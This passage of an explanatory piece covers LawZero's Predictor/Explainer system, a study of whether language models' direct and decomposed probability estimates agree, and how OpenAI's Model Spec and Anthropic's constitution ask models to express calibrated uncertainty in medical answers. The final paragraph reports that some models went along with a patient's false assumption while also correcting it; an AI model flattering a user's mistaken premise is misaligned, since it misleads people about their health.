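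So far the case for the system is mostly mathematical. The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. It lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. Averaging theories also can't help if none of them is good, so the system relies heavily on the Explainer to think of the right ones. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

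Ordinary language models can already answer a question in both ways, and the two answers should agree. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether they do in seven recent models. In one kind of problem, a model read an inspection log for a fault with three possible causes. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of an outcome, the probability of each cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. Potash then compared the model's direct estimate of the outcome's probability with the weighted average calculated from its other estimates, as in the drug example.

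The two differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were significantly less consistent. Much of GLM's disagreement varied as Potash reworded the question, so averaging several attempts would help. A good part of the disagreement for Gemini and Haiku persisted across wordings.

In every model, the direct estimate tended to be further from the truth when the two answers disagreed more. This is partly inevitable, because two different answers can't both be correct. The pattern is still useful, because a system can measure the disagreement without knowing the truth and could use it to warn the user that its answer is unreliable.

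Averaging over explanations didn't always give the better answer, though. When the two answers were far apart, the average over explanations was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's cases, but the direct estimate had the smaller error for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Potash also gave the models the possible causes, whereas the Explainer would have to generate explanations itself.

### What developers ask of their models

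The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, contains an example close to the medical one. A user gets dizzy when standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. OpenAI (2025) approves of a reply that begins "Dizziness can have many possible causes". It then says this kind of dizziness is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing, and mentions what can lead to it and when to see a doctor. OpenAI disapproves of the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension."

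Both replies name the same condition, which is probably the right one. The approved reply also allows for other causes and gives the user something to do. It combines an explanation with a probability, but it expresses the probability only with the word "typically", which wouldn't help a patient decide whether the chance of a disease is above or below a 1% threshold.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, lists "Express uncertainty" among its guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". If someone with an undiagnosed lump asks for lymphoma treatments, the unsupported premise is that the lump is lymphoma.

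Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be "calibrated", conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to volunteer information that the user would want. Calibration alone would allow a reply that mentioned only the common illness and its 63% probability. The second request is a reason to mention the rare disease as well, because a patient with a 6% chance of having it would want to know that a cheap test is worth taking.

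These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. In the study of questions from Reddit, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often both corrected a patient's false assumption and went along with it in the same answer.
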